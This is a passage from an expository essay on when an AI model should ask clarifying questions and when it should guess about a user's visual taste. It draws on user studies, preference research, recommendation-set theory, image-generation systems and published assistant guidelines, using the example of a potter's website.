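A question can also affect how carefully people look at the result. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested this with 180 people and an assistant that recommended purchases and plans. Each person dealt with three of six situations, such as buying earbuds, renting a flat or arranging a group dinner. Half of the participants received a recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two questions.

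Every situation involved three smaller decisions, each with a firm requirement and a preference that the request left open. Someone buying a smart lock, for example, needed it installed within a week but might want to fit it themselves or hire someone. Each question offered two options, with an advantage and a drawback of each. The researchers wrote the recommendations, of about 200 words each, in advance, and for every participant two of the three broke one requirement. A faulty recommendation might match a buyer's preference for fitting the lock themselves but suggest one that would arrive after two weeks.

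People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied (5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for those who had not). They also checked less and accepted more, as the table shows.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing a response | 81 s | 55 s |
| Accepted unchanged: all responses | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged: correct responses | 61% | 76% |
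| Accepted unchanged: faulty responses | 39% | 52% |
| Asked for another option because of a personal preference | 19% | 11% |

Some of the extra acceptance probably came from better recommendations. The researchers chose at random for any preference the assistant hadn't asked about. Someone with a firm view on all three preferences had a one-in-eight chance of getting everything they wanted without questions, and a one-in-two chance with them. Requests based on personal preference fell by 8 percentage points, while acceptance rose by 14. These figures aren't exactly comparable, because one message could contain several kinds of request, but they suggest that better fit explains a good part of the rise.

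The random choices also make questions look more useful than they would be for a capable assistant, because an assistant that guesses right 60% or 70% of the time would gain less from asking.

Better fit can't fully explain how people treated the faults. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a response with a fault in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the fault was in the remaining part. They also pointed out the fault less often when it was in a part they had been asked about (23% compared with 37%). Yet both kinds of response fitted equally well overall, because each followed two of the person's stated preferences and filled in the third at random.

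Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have felt that the matter was settled once they had discussed the installation of the lock. Or they may have skimmed the paragraph because it visibly followed their choice, and read more closely where the recommendation ignored their wishes. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but researchers could do so by collecting everyone's preferences beforehand and tailoring both groups' recommendations to them. If people skimmed because the recommendation visibly matched their preferences, a correct guess would make them as careless as a question does.

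The drop in reviewing time may also overstate the time saved, because it excludes the time spent on the questions. People who had answered them had already thought about two of the three decisions, so they may have done some of their evaluation before reviewing.

All the faults were broken requirements that people could check against a list. The clearest risk is therefore that the potter, having asked for a dark page and received one, won't notice a practical fault, such as a booking form that is hard to read against it. The experiment can't show whether a question about colour would also make the potter more tolerant of an ugly typeface. The participants also didn't have to live with their decisions, and a potter who is about to publish the page may look harder. Still, an assistant can easily follow Zheng and colleagues' suggestion to check its own work most carefully in the parts it has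 asked about.

### Before, during or after the work

If the assistant asks before starting, the user is still at the screen and no work is wasted, but they have to answer without seeing anything. If it asks after producing a draft, the user has something to react to, though the draft may narrow what they ask for. If it asks halfway through, the user has usually turned to something else and often still has nothing to look at.

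*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured how the value of an answer changes during a task. The researchers had AI models carry out 84 office, programming and data tasks with important details removed. They supplied the missing details in a message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format", after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the model typically needed with full instructions. In other runs, the models had the details from the start or never received them. The models couldn't ask questions, so the measured effect of timing doesn't depend on how good their questions are.

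The table gives the share of tasks that a model completed at least once in three attempts. "Goal" means the request didn't make clear what to produce, and "input" means it didn't specify which data to use.

| Missing detail | From the start | After 10% | After 50% | After 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks with software tools: goal | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Short tasks with software tools: input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
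| Repairing code: goal | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Repairing code: input | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

On the short tasks, a message about the goal helped almost as much after 10% of the work as at the start, but hardly at all by the end. When code needed repair, late information still helped considerably. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

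Late messages also wasted more work. The researchers counted the steps that a model took before the message but skipped when it had full instructions. On the office tasks, there were no such steps when the message came after 10% of the work, but they made up 22% of the earlier steps when it came after 90%. Some of them may have given the model useful information, so the actual waste is probably smaller.

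The paper's results mostly contradict the stronger claim in its abstract, that information after the midpoint is worse than none. Of the 22 results for messages at the 70% and 90% points, across all tasks and types of detail, 12 are better than never receiving the information, 4 are the same and 6 are worse, most of them by a few percentage points or less.

The researchers explain the decline by how much of the work depends on the missing detail. If C(t) is the share of the steps taken by time t that depend on it, they propose that:

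value of the answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

This suggests that a question about taste can wait if little of the work depends on the answer. An assistant can write the potter's text and build the booking form before it knows the background colour, so C(t) stays low and a late answer is nearly as good as an early one. Whether the page should be built around photographs or words affects almost everything, so the assistant should ask that at the start. The overall style of a single generated picture also affects everything from the beginning.

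Models did not time their own questions well. In 300 further sessions, the researchers told three models that details might be missing and let them ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three, so the figures may be out of date. The experiments had no human users, so they did not measure how disruptive a question halfway through would be.

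Long tasks that run without supervision make both asking and guessing more consequential. Suppose the potter asks for a web page, a leaflet and a month of social media posts in the same style, then leaves for the afternoon. A wrong guess now affects every piece, so correcting it might be twice as much trouble, with a loss of 0.6 instead of 0.3. The other figures from the worked example stay the same, including the 30% of mismatched potters who keep the wrong result at a loss of 1. The average loss from a wrong guess rises from 0.51 to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72. Guessing is wrong 40% of the time, so its expected loss is 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.288. Asking before the potter leaves still gives the wrong result 25% of the time, so its expected loss is 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.23. Asking is now better by about 0.06, compared with about 0.03 in the original example.

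If the assistant stops to ask after the potter has gone, work stops until they return. If that delay adds a loss of 0.2, the loss from asking rises to 0.43 and guessing is clearly better. The assistant should therefore look for important gaps in the request before it begins. If it finds one later, it can leave the potter a question and continue with its best guess, starting with the parts that don't depend on the answer.

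### When answering is part of the work

Answering a question takes time, but some researchers think it can benefit the user in ways beyond a better result, especially in creative work. In *The Dearth of the Author in AI-Supported Writing* (2024), Max Kreminski argues that AI tools let people produce a lot of text while making few creative decisions, so the text expresses little of what they meant. By that standard, a potter who asks for a "clean but warm" page and accepts the result has hardly designed anything. A good question would give the potter another decision to make, which Kreminski would count as a benefit.

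An experiment by Barrett Anderson, Jash Shah and Kreminski (2024) gives this argument some support. In it, 36 people came up with ideas using either ChatGPT or Oblique Strategies, a set of cards with cryptic suggestions for artists who are stuck. With ChatGPT, people had more ideas and more detailed ones, but they felt less responsible for them, and different people's ideas were more alike. The cards leave the user to supply the content, as clarifying questions do, though they are not clarifying questions themselves.

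More direct evidence comes from Nikhita Joshi and Daniel Vogel (2025), who had people write short stories themselves or have an AI write them from prompts of various lengths. People who wrote longer prompts felt more strongly that the story was theirs, and their comments suggest they had thought more about the plot. The benefit levelled off once the prompt was about three quarters as long as the story. Most people wouldn't write that much to get a web page, but a few open questions could get them to do some of the same thinking.

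Questions can also help people find out what they want. When GPT-4 interviewed people for a study by Li and colleagues, some said that it raised considerations they hadn't thought of. In web search, *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) found questions with suggested answers promising for exploratory searches, where people explore a subject without a precise target. Similarly, if an assistant designing a potter's first website asks whether visitors should notice the pots or the potter first, the potter may realise that the page should show someone at work.

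Easy questions may not give people much sense of authorship, however. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who chose between ready-made options felt that the assistant understood them better. But they rated their own ability to communicate what mattered at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 5.5 for people who answered no questions. Open questions probably give people a greater sense of authorship, but they take longer to answer.

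How much an assistant should ask therefore depends partly on whether the user wants to make the decisions. The potter might happily spend ten minutes answering questions about the text that tells the studio's story but resent a single question about the booking form's typeface.

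## Asking in words or showing examples

A question in words works only if the potter knows what they like and can describe it. Experiments with posters, faces and jam suggest that people can often choose between things in front of them even when they can't explain why. If so, the potter may do better by pointing at a draft.

### Explaining a preference can change it

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) had 43 female students look at five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, which other students had liked in an earlier test. The other three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half of the women wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters. Afterwards, believing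 the experiment was over, each woman picked one to take home while nobody was watching.

Of the 21 women who had not explained their taste, 20 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. About 25 days later, a different experimenter phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what price they would sell it for. Women who had given reasons were less satisfied, by about half a standard deviation. The two groups had rated their chosen posters equally highly on the day they picked them, so the difference in satisfaction emerged later.

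Wilson and colleagues think that people mention whatever is easy to put into words, whether or not it caused their reaction. The participants gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, but nearly as many against the paintings as for them. Their ratings then correlated strongly with the reasons they had written (0.93 on average). Over the following weeks, the reasons presumably faded and the women went back to seeing posters as they usually did. The researchers had to infer this return because they had not recorded anyone's opinion before the writing task. Only nine women took a humorous poster, too few to establish whether they were the ones who regretted their choice.

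Giving reasons lowered satisfaction mainly among women who had taken few art courses. Those with more training were almost as satisfied after giving reasons as without, though the sample was too small to be sure that training made the difference. A potter's trained eye for clay and glaze may not extend to web typography.

An earlier study found a similar effect with food. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to rate strawberry jams, and those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert tasters. But people need not share an expert's taste in jam. The poster experiment avoids this problem by judging choices by the person's own later satisfaction.

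These participants explained *why* they liked something they could already see. Wilson and colleagues cite other research in which people who attended to a feeling without explaining it did not change their attitudes in this way. So "Do you prefer this page or that one?" is probably safer than "What do you like about this one?" The experiment didn't test asking people to describe a page that doesn't exist yet, but there too people tend to mention whatever is easy to name. A potter may write "simple, neutral colours" because those words come to mind more easily than words for how daylight looks on unglazed clay.

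### Giving reasons for a choice nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

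People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. Even when they could look for as long as they liked and the faces were not much alike, they noticed no more than 27%. Their explanations of the swapped choices were as detailed, confident and emotional as their explanations of real ones. Some praised features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others described the face they had originally picked, so the first choice still had some influence on what they said. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

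Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and colleagues repeated the trick in 2010 with jam and tea in a supermarket. Shoppers tasted or smelled two varieties, chose one and then sampled what they thought was their choice, but the experimenters had switched the contents of the containers. They caught no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even for flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In Singapore, people in a computerised version of the face experiment noticed 16.9% of swaps at the time, according to *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists further replications, including some with moral decisions.

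The replications measure whether people *report* a swap, and people may notice more swaps than they report. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tracked the pupils of people choosing between colour photographs or faces on a screen, because pupils widen with surprise. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not the person mentioned anything. People also spotted swaps more readily when the two pictures differed more in beauty. Grassi and colleagues conclude that participants often detect the change and keep quiet, perhaps because they think they pressed the wrong key or feel awkward about accusing the experimenter.

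A wider pupil doesn't prove that someone consciously knew about the swap, and in the experiment with colour photographs only 11 people provided pupil data for swaps they had not reported. The participants in that experiment were also guessing which photograph had scored higher in a contest, which isn't quite the same as choosing by taste. Still, the dispute matters little to the potter's assistant, because both readings give reason not to rely on what people say afterwards. The potter may sincerely explain a liking they never had, or may see that the page is not the one they asked for and say nothing.

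### Whether a taste exists before the question

If explaining their reasons can lead people away from a Monet, perhaps they had no settled preference to report. Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference when someone asks for it, and that the method of asking affects the result. In a standard example, from his experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein, people compared pairs of bets. Many chose the bet with the better chance of winning but set a higher selling price on the one with the larger prize, which they would not have done if they had a fixed value for each bet.

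Itamar Simonson replied in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008) that such experiments make preferences look more arbitrary than they are. People also have inherent preferences, which may lie dormant until they experience the right thing. A shopper may not know whether a "medium" pillow would suit them, but the shop assistant's question did not create the comfort they feel on lying down.

Two of the experiments above fit Simonson's view better. In the Singapore study, people liked a face more after being led to believe they had chosen it, but the change lasted minutes and was gone when researchers retested them days or weeks later. The poster owners also seem to have drifted back to their usual taste. In both cases, the method of asking changed people's answers for a while without replacing their underlying taste. However, people have looked at faces and pictures all their lives. A potter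 who has never thought about web typography may have a much less developed taste to return to.

Showing the potter examples helps on either view, because people need to see something either to form a preference or to recognize a dormant one. The views differ over what to do with the answer. If the potter has just constructed a liking for dark pages, it may not last the week, so the assistant should have the potter look at the design again on another day before two thousand leaflets are printed.

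### What style words leave open

Even a potter with a firm preference has to express it in words, which the assistant may interpret differently. Pranav and colleagues quote a 1995 example from the computer scientist Rosalind Picard. Two people talking about a "city scene" can both be using the phrase correctly while one imagines skyscrapers, cars and smog and the other imagines landscaped greenery and colourful people.

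"Modern" is at least as ambiguous. Design historians use it for an early and mid-twentieth-century movement that favoured plain geometric forms, but many people use it for anything that looks current. A potter who asks for a "warm" page may mean reddish colours, soft lighting or a friendly tone in the text. Specialists and clients can also disagree about what an object conveys. In a 2000 study by Shang Hwa Hsu and colleagues, designers and ordinary users rated the same telephones on pairs of descriptive words, and the two groups often perceived them differently. A language model that has learned style words largely from professional writing could easily misinterpret the potter's request for the same reason.

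A choice of words can still be ambiguous. "Pale or dark?" is clear enough, but with "modern or traditional?" the potter and the assistant can agree on a word while picturing different pages. A draft shows what the assistant means, but it combines many design choices. If the potter picks the dark page, they may like the brown background, the heavy typeface or just the photograph of the bowl. The assistant could ask which of these decided it, but people are unreliable at explaining such choices.

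### Why a set of drafts can be a good question

An assistant can show the potter several drafts both to offer pages the potter will like and to learn from the choice. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that under fairly general conditions the best set of drafts to recommend is also the best set to ask about, so the assistant doesn't need to add odd or extreme pages that nobody would want to keep just to learn more.

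The result can be written in the notation used earlier, where b(θ) is the probability that the potter wants θ, and U(θ, a) is the utility of page a to such a potter. If the potter simply keeps their favourite from a set of pages S, the set's expected value as a recommendation is:

R(S) = Σ b(θ) × (the highest U(θ, a) among the pages a in S), summed over every θ

When the assistant uses S as a question, it updates its beliefs after the potter picks a page and then delivers whatever page is now best, which need not be in S. The value of the set as a question is:

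Q(S) = Σ p(a) × V(b′), summed over every page a in S

Here p(a) is the probability that the potter picks page a, and V(b′) is the expected utility of the best page after that choice. For any given number of drafts, the set with the highest R also has the highest Q, and its R and Q are equal.

The proof has two steps. First, Q(S) is at least as high as R(S), because after the potter picks a page, the assistant can deliver that page or a better one. Second, suppose we replace each page in any set S with the best page to deliver if the potter picks it. A potter who chooses freely from the new set does at least as well as one who receives the page matched to their choice from S, so the new set's R is at least as high as the old set's Q. Together, these steps show that the best recommendation set and the best question are equally good.

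Suppose the assistant can draft a cream page, a white page or a dark one. It assigns a 35% chance to the potter wanting cream, 25% to white and 40% to dark. The page the potter wants has a utility of 1. If that page is cream or white, the other pale page has a utility of 0.9 and the dark one 0.4. If it is dark, each pale page has a utility of 0.4.

| Drafts shown | Expected utility if the potter keeps the favourite | Gain over sending only the cream page |
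|---|---|---|
| Cream | 0.735 | – |
| Cream and white | 0.760 | 0.025 |
| White and dark | 0.965 | 0.230 |
| Cream and dark | 0.975 | 0.240 |
| All three | 1.000 | 0.265 |

The two pale pages have the highest individual expected utilities, at 0.735 and 0.725, compared with 0.64 for the dark page, but together they make the worst pair. Viappiani and Boutilier warn against filling a set with the options that score highest individually, as many search and recommendation systems do. An assistant asked for "two options" could easily do the same by producing the page it rates highest twice, with a slightly different background.

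In the table, a third draft adds only 0.025, so it is worth making only if the extra waiting and looking bother the potter less than that. Under the theorem's conditions, each draft adds no more than it would have added to a smaller set. It is therefore reasonable to build a set one page at a time, starting with the best guess and then adding whichever page would most help the people the first one doesn't suit. This is also much faster than searching for the exact optimum. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports a test with 506 products in which an exact search took two weeks to find the best question and two days to find the best recommendation, while adding products one at a time took under a second.

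This theorem has several limits when applied to a real potter. It assumes that looking at the drafts doesn't change what the potter wants. It applies only to the next question, and a different set of drafts might be better as the first of several. It compares sets of drafts only with other sets of the same size, so it doesn't show that drafts are better than a question in words. The basic version also assumes that the potter always picks the page they like best.

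*On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets* (2020), a longer follow-up, relaxes this last assumption. If the user has the same small chance of picking each less-preferred option by mistake, the result still holds for sets up to a given size. If mistakes are more likely between options of similar value, the best recommendation set is a nearly optimal question. Adding a draft that nobody prefers can also do harm, because the user might pick it by mistake.

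For the potter, seeing drafts is more practical than being interviewed about typefaces, because they can stop after any round and have a page they could use.

### Adaptive Prompt Elicitation

The theorem gives a rule for choosing drafts from a known list, but an assistant has to invent its options. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes APE, a system that invents options for pictures. It shows small visual differences one at a time instead of whole competing designs.

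APE starts by turning the user's request into a list of features and values, such as "subject: mountain". A language model then suggests other features that matter for this kind of picture, which for a portrait might include facial expression and gaze direction. To estimate what the user would want, the model writes several complete descriptions that are consistent with the list so far. If most of them have soft lighting, APE treats soft lighting as probable. These estimates come from the language model's general knowledge, not from what the user has liked before.

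The system considers several possible questions, each about one feature with a handful of options, and scores each question as:

score = α × H

H is the system's uncertainty about the answer, measured as entropy, and the weight α is how much the feature affects the whole picture. Suppose the assistant gives the potter a 60% chance of wanting a pale background and a 40% chance of wanting a dark one, and gives colour a high weight of 0.9. The score is 0.97 × 0.9, or about 0.87. If four heading typefaces are equally likely, the entropy is higher, at 2 bits, but with a weight of 0.3 the score is only 0.6, so APE would ask about colour.

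The weight keeps the system from asking about trivia, which plain information gain would allow. But each feature has a single weight, whatever the options are. A choice between cream and white would get a full bit of entropy and the high weight for colour, even if the potter hardly cared which they got. The same question would score close to zero on value of information.

After picking a question, APE generates a picture for each option with the same random starting point and settings, so little besides the chosen feature should differ. The user clicks one or selects "Other" and types an answer. APE adds the result to its list, writes new complete descriptions that match the list, and asks again. The list stays on the screen, where the user can correct it at any time. When the user asks for the finished image, a language model first writes guidelines for prompting that image generator and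 then turns the list into a full prompt.

Wen and colleagues first tested APE with simulated users who had a target image or description. One of the two test sets contained 29 professional design tasks, including logos, posters and interiors. The table gives the average similarity between the generated and target images on two automatic measures.

| Method | DINOv2 similarity | DreamSim similarity |
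|---|---|---|
| Original short request | 0.471 | 0.554 |
| Automatic rewriting, no questions | 0.513 | 0.557 |
| Questions chosen by a language model without the scoring rule | 0.596 | 0.611 |
| APE | 0.613 | 0.621 |

Most of the improvement came from asking questions at all. The scoring rule added little to the final result, but reached it in fewer rounds. For business cards, APE did worse than the simpler questions. The gains on the other test set, 30 everyday pictures, were much smaller. All the simulated users had a definite target, so this test is better evidence of how well a method recovers a known design than of how well it finds out what someone likes.

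The study with people is closer to the potter's situation. Wen and colleagues gave each of 128 people one of eight kinds of task, such as designing a logo, a poster or a dream interior, and let them decide what they wanted. Half used APE and half wrote and rewrote their own prompts, all for up to 15 minutes. Participants then rated how well the system had helped them reach what they had in mind. Out of 28 points, APE averaged 21.8 and prompt writing 18.2. The two groups reported similar mental effort, but APE users generated fewer finished images before stopping, an average of 4.9 compared with 8.1.

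People who rarely used image generators gave APE the same ratings as people who used them every week. Among those writing their own prompts, frequent users were somewhat happier with the result, though the difference could be due to chance. These results are consistent with APE's questions replacing a skill that beginners lack.

The comparison doesn't show whether the pictures caused the benefit. Every option in APE had a written label as well as an image, and nobody in the study answered the same questions from the labels alone. The benefit may have come from the questions, the pictures, the editable list or the automatic prompt writing. The ratings also covered both how much people liked the final image and how well the system supported them.

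Some participants said the questions had given them new preferences as well as recording existing ones. One said that a question about lighting "made me realize I cared about that". Another began with a 21-word description of a bedroom and ended with a 160-word one that included pop art and lights under the furniture. The pictures may have uncovered tastes the person already had, or the person may have accepted these details because the system offered them. Calling the participants three weeks later, as Wilson and colleagues did, would have helped to tell which.

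### Other ways of asking about images

Meera Hahn and colleagues, in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024), tried asking users about images in words. Their agents break a request into objects, attributes and relations, and assign probabilities to the parts that the user left open. Users can see and edit this "belief graph", and the agents ask clarifying questions about it. In tests with simulated users who could see the target image, images made after the questions scored at least twice as high on an automatic measure of similarity to the target as images made without them. In a separate study, at least 90% of people said the agents and graphs would help their work, but this doesn't show that they got pictures they liked better.

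Questions in words can bring out things that the pictures on the screen don't show. If the potter forgot to mention that the studio also runs children's classes, "What should visitors be able to do on the page?" may reveal it, but a choice between a pale and a dark draft won't. In preference-guided prompt optimization, which Zhipeng Li, Yi-Chi Liao and Christian Holz presented in 2026, users only pick the images they prefer, and the system works out how to change the prompt. Pranav and colleagues point out that this assumes the first prompt already contains the essential elements, and Li, Liao and Holz acknowledge that a missing main object is hard to recover because there are so many possibilities. Their method suits a potter who has supplied all the content and wants to settle the look without describing it.

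In 2024, Ofir Nabati, Boutilier and others on a Google team described PASTA, which also learns from choices between images but plans over several rounds. A multimodal language model proposes different ways to expand the user's prompt, and PASTA selects a varied set of them to show. After each choice, PASTA offers a new set. The researchers trained it on sessions with human raters and simulated users, and fitted a model that sorts people into several preference types. Human raters judged its results better than those of the comparison methods.

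PASTA is trained on earlier sessions, so unlike APE, it has evidence of what real people tended to choose next. It could learn, for example, that people who pick a dark image early often want strong contrast too. But a model that sorts people into types will do so even if taste varies smoothly, so a potter's first two clicks may place them in a group they only partly resemble.

No study has compared these four systems with one another. Users must answer in words with Hahn's agents and judge one feature at a time with APE, while the other two systems only require a preference between whole pictures. Judging single features gives clearer information, but whole drafts show whether the parts work together. For example, a potter may like a heavy typeface on a dark page and dislike it on a pale one.

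### When examples get in the way

Examples take more time and computation to produce than they appear to. APE users answered an average of about 10.6 questions each, and every question included several pictures. APE saved about three finished images per person, but that figure excludes the pictures in the questions, so the system probably generated more images in total than people writing their own prompts did. Some users found it slow, even with a fast image model. Web pages take longer, since a strong model can spend several minutes on each one. The assistant can reduce the wait by drafting only the top of the page or, as Wen and colleagues suggest, by using a fast model for the examples and a better one for the final version.

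A model's default style can make the examples nearly alike, so the assistant has to decide how they will differ before drafting them. The worked example suggests choosing a second page to suit the potter who would dislike the first. This is harder than it sounds because the assistant has to imagine a taste it considers less likely.

Because of design fixation, the options an assistant leaves out may matter more than the ones it shows. Users of APE chose "Other" in fewer than 5% of their answers, and 46 of the 64 never chose it. Wen and colleagues suggest that the options may have covered what most people wanted, or that typing an alternative may have been too much trouble. An assistant could add a "neither of these" option that requires no description, and draft something different if the user picks it.

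Too many options may also put people off. In an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000), 30% of shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams later bought one, compared with 3% of those who stopped at a display of 24. But Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues (2010) combined 50 experiments on choice overload and found an average effect of almost zero. Alexander Chernev and colleagues (2015) found that it was more likely when the options were hard to compare and people were unsure what they wanted. Both conditions apply to a potter looking at web designs, but two or three drafts are far fewer than 24 jams, so waiting for the drafts is a bigger drawback than choosing among them.

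### Which kind of question, and how many

Open questions are best for things the potter knows and the assistant can't guess, such as what the page is for or what it must contain. They can also work for taste if they ask for an example instead of a description. The potter can answer "Is there a website whose look you like?" with a link, which shows the assistant a page the potter chose without being influenced by the assistant's drafts.

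A study of image requests gives some idea of what a good open question achieves. Pranav and colleagues had 76 people write a prompt to reproduce a photograph and then answer up to 15 questions from an assistant, stopping whenever they liked. The assistant was an ordinary small language model in some rounds and a version trained to ask better questions in others. Participants saw no generated images until the end.

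| Average per round | Ordinary model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in the whole exchange | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 s | 440 s |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained model asked fewer yes-or-no questions. Its questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. People read and wrote more in total but finished sooner and matched the photograph better, although both gains in similarity were small. A few substantial questions seem to work better than many quick ones when the user can see what they are describing. A potter with no photograph would find long answers harder to write and might make up plausible details.

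Multiple-choice questions in words suit preferences that people can name without ambiguity. The potter can answer "pale or dark?" or "mostly photographs or mostly text?" in a second, and drafting pages to find out would waste several minutes. Pictures are worth making when the words could mean different things, as with "modern" and "warm", or when the potter answers "I'm not sure". In the sweater study by Saracay and colleagues, everyone asked for an example or an explanation at some point, so an assistant that starts with words should be ready to show something. Pranav and colleagues mention a design system, A-MPQC, that switches between open-ended, multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which demand different amounts of effort, as the user answers or rejects them.

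No experiment has asked people the same questions about their own visual taste in all three formats, so the evidence for using pictures is indirect. The poster and face experiments show problems with explaining a choice, but explaining is only part of answering a question in words. APE's users did better than people who wrote prompts, but nobody asked the prompt writers any questions. Still, it is reasonable to expect that a potter will judge a dark page more reliably by looking at one than by answering a question about it in words.

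The evidence on how many questions to ask is just as indirect, but it suggests a few at most. People copying a photograph stopped after a median of three answers per round. The trained model's advantage over the ordinary one was clearest when people answered three to five questions, but they chose when to stop, so this doesn't show that three to five is the best number. APE users answered more than ten, but rated only 53% of the questions useful, and some wanted to skip questions or go back. Each question also took only a click, and the users were paid to complete the session.

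For a routine web page, the assistant probably only needs to offer one choice between two clearly different drafts, after a short question if it doesn't know what the page is for. Another round makes sense when the potter rejects both drafts or the design is going to print. The assistant could then keep the page the potter preferred and vary only its most noticeable feature, such as the typeface, so that the potter can show what they like without having to explain it.

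## What assistants are told to do, and what they do

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their assistants should behave. Both companies tell the assistant to use its judgment in weighing whether to ask or guess. Most of the published examples concern facts, code or risky actions, so applying them to the potter's page takes some interpretation.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, had a default titled "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By February 2025 the title had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to his *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

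OpenAI explained the guideline in more detail in a later version, which it used before a major revision in October 2026. The assistant should first try to fill gaps from the conversation, files or the web, and ask the user only if it is still uncertain. It should weigh the harm from a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and state trivial assumptions so that the user can correct them. It should normally try the task and mention what information would improve the result, unless a mistake would be too harmful or the task is too unclear to attempt. Where possible, it should ask and start work at the same time.

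For the potter, this probably means a pale page with a one-sentence offer to make a darker one. In the worked example, that response did slightly better than asking in words. Showing both pages did better still, but the guideline barely covers that option. Its nearest mention is "sketching candidate plans" before a question.

In OpenAI's examples, the assistant should sometimes ask and sometimes guess. When a user wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband, it should ask whether the card should be romantic or funny and whether there are memories to include, because a generic card would not help much. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, it should answer for Rochester, New York, and add that the user may have meant a different Rochester. When a user asks for the roster of "the giants", it should ask which team they mean or cover every team, unless it remembers which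 one the user follows. OpenAI doesn't explain why it treats Rochester and the Giants differently. Perhaps one Rochester is much more likely to be meant than the other, while three professional teams are all plausible.

The card is the example most like the potter's page, and it supports asking. But the assistant needs both the couple's memories and a tone for the card, and only the tone is a matter of taste. The assistant can't invent the memories. If the user had supplied them and left the tone open, the assistant could have written a sweet card and offered a funny one without contradicting the example. Likewise, the potter's request may justify a question about the studio but not one about colour.

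The guideline treats automated use differently. In one example, a developer asks for code to be translated from Python to JavaScript and wants only code in reply. The assistant should assume a common environment for running the code and state that assumption in a comment. OpenAI counts asking about the environment as a violation. A question in place of code could break the program receiving the reply. Many website builders also send requests to a model through a program. If the model put its assumption about the colour scheme in a comment in the page's code, the potter would never see it.

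In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced that it had reorganised the Spec around five values on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance and added a section on how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what people prefer. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in practice. On Mowshowitz's reading, the model should cover every interpretation of an ambiguous request if it can, and seek clarification as needed. It should also adjust to what it knows about the user without overgeneralising or overriding details of the request, and work this knowledge in silently or naturally where possible.

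When the model uses a remembered style preference without saying so, the potter can't easily correct it. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases, and this applies here too.

Other instructions can also override any of this. Guidelines are the weakest rules in the Spec, and Mowshowitz notes that context can override them implicitly. For example, if a potter has answered "you choose" to two earlier questions, the model has good reason not to ask a third.

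### Anthropic's constitution and guides

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to find the most plausible interpretation of a request, taking it neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should also respect standards that people might never mention, such as staying in the programming language they are already using. It should not assume too much about what someone "really" wants, and it should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

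Taste resembles those unmentioned standards but can be harder to infer. Claude can see the programming language in the user's code, but it can see the potter's colours only if the studio already has a logo or packaging. It is unclear whether "clean but warm" counts as genuinely ambiguous. If ambiguity means that several results would fit, nearly every design request qualifies and Claude should ask constantly. If it means that Claude can't tell what the words mean, Claude should hardly ever ask about taste.

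The constitution is more specific about long tasks that Claude does alone. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to ask its question while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse. If the potter has left for the afternoon, Claude could leave a note about the colour and write the page so that one setting changes the colour throughout.

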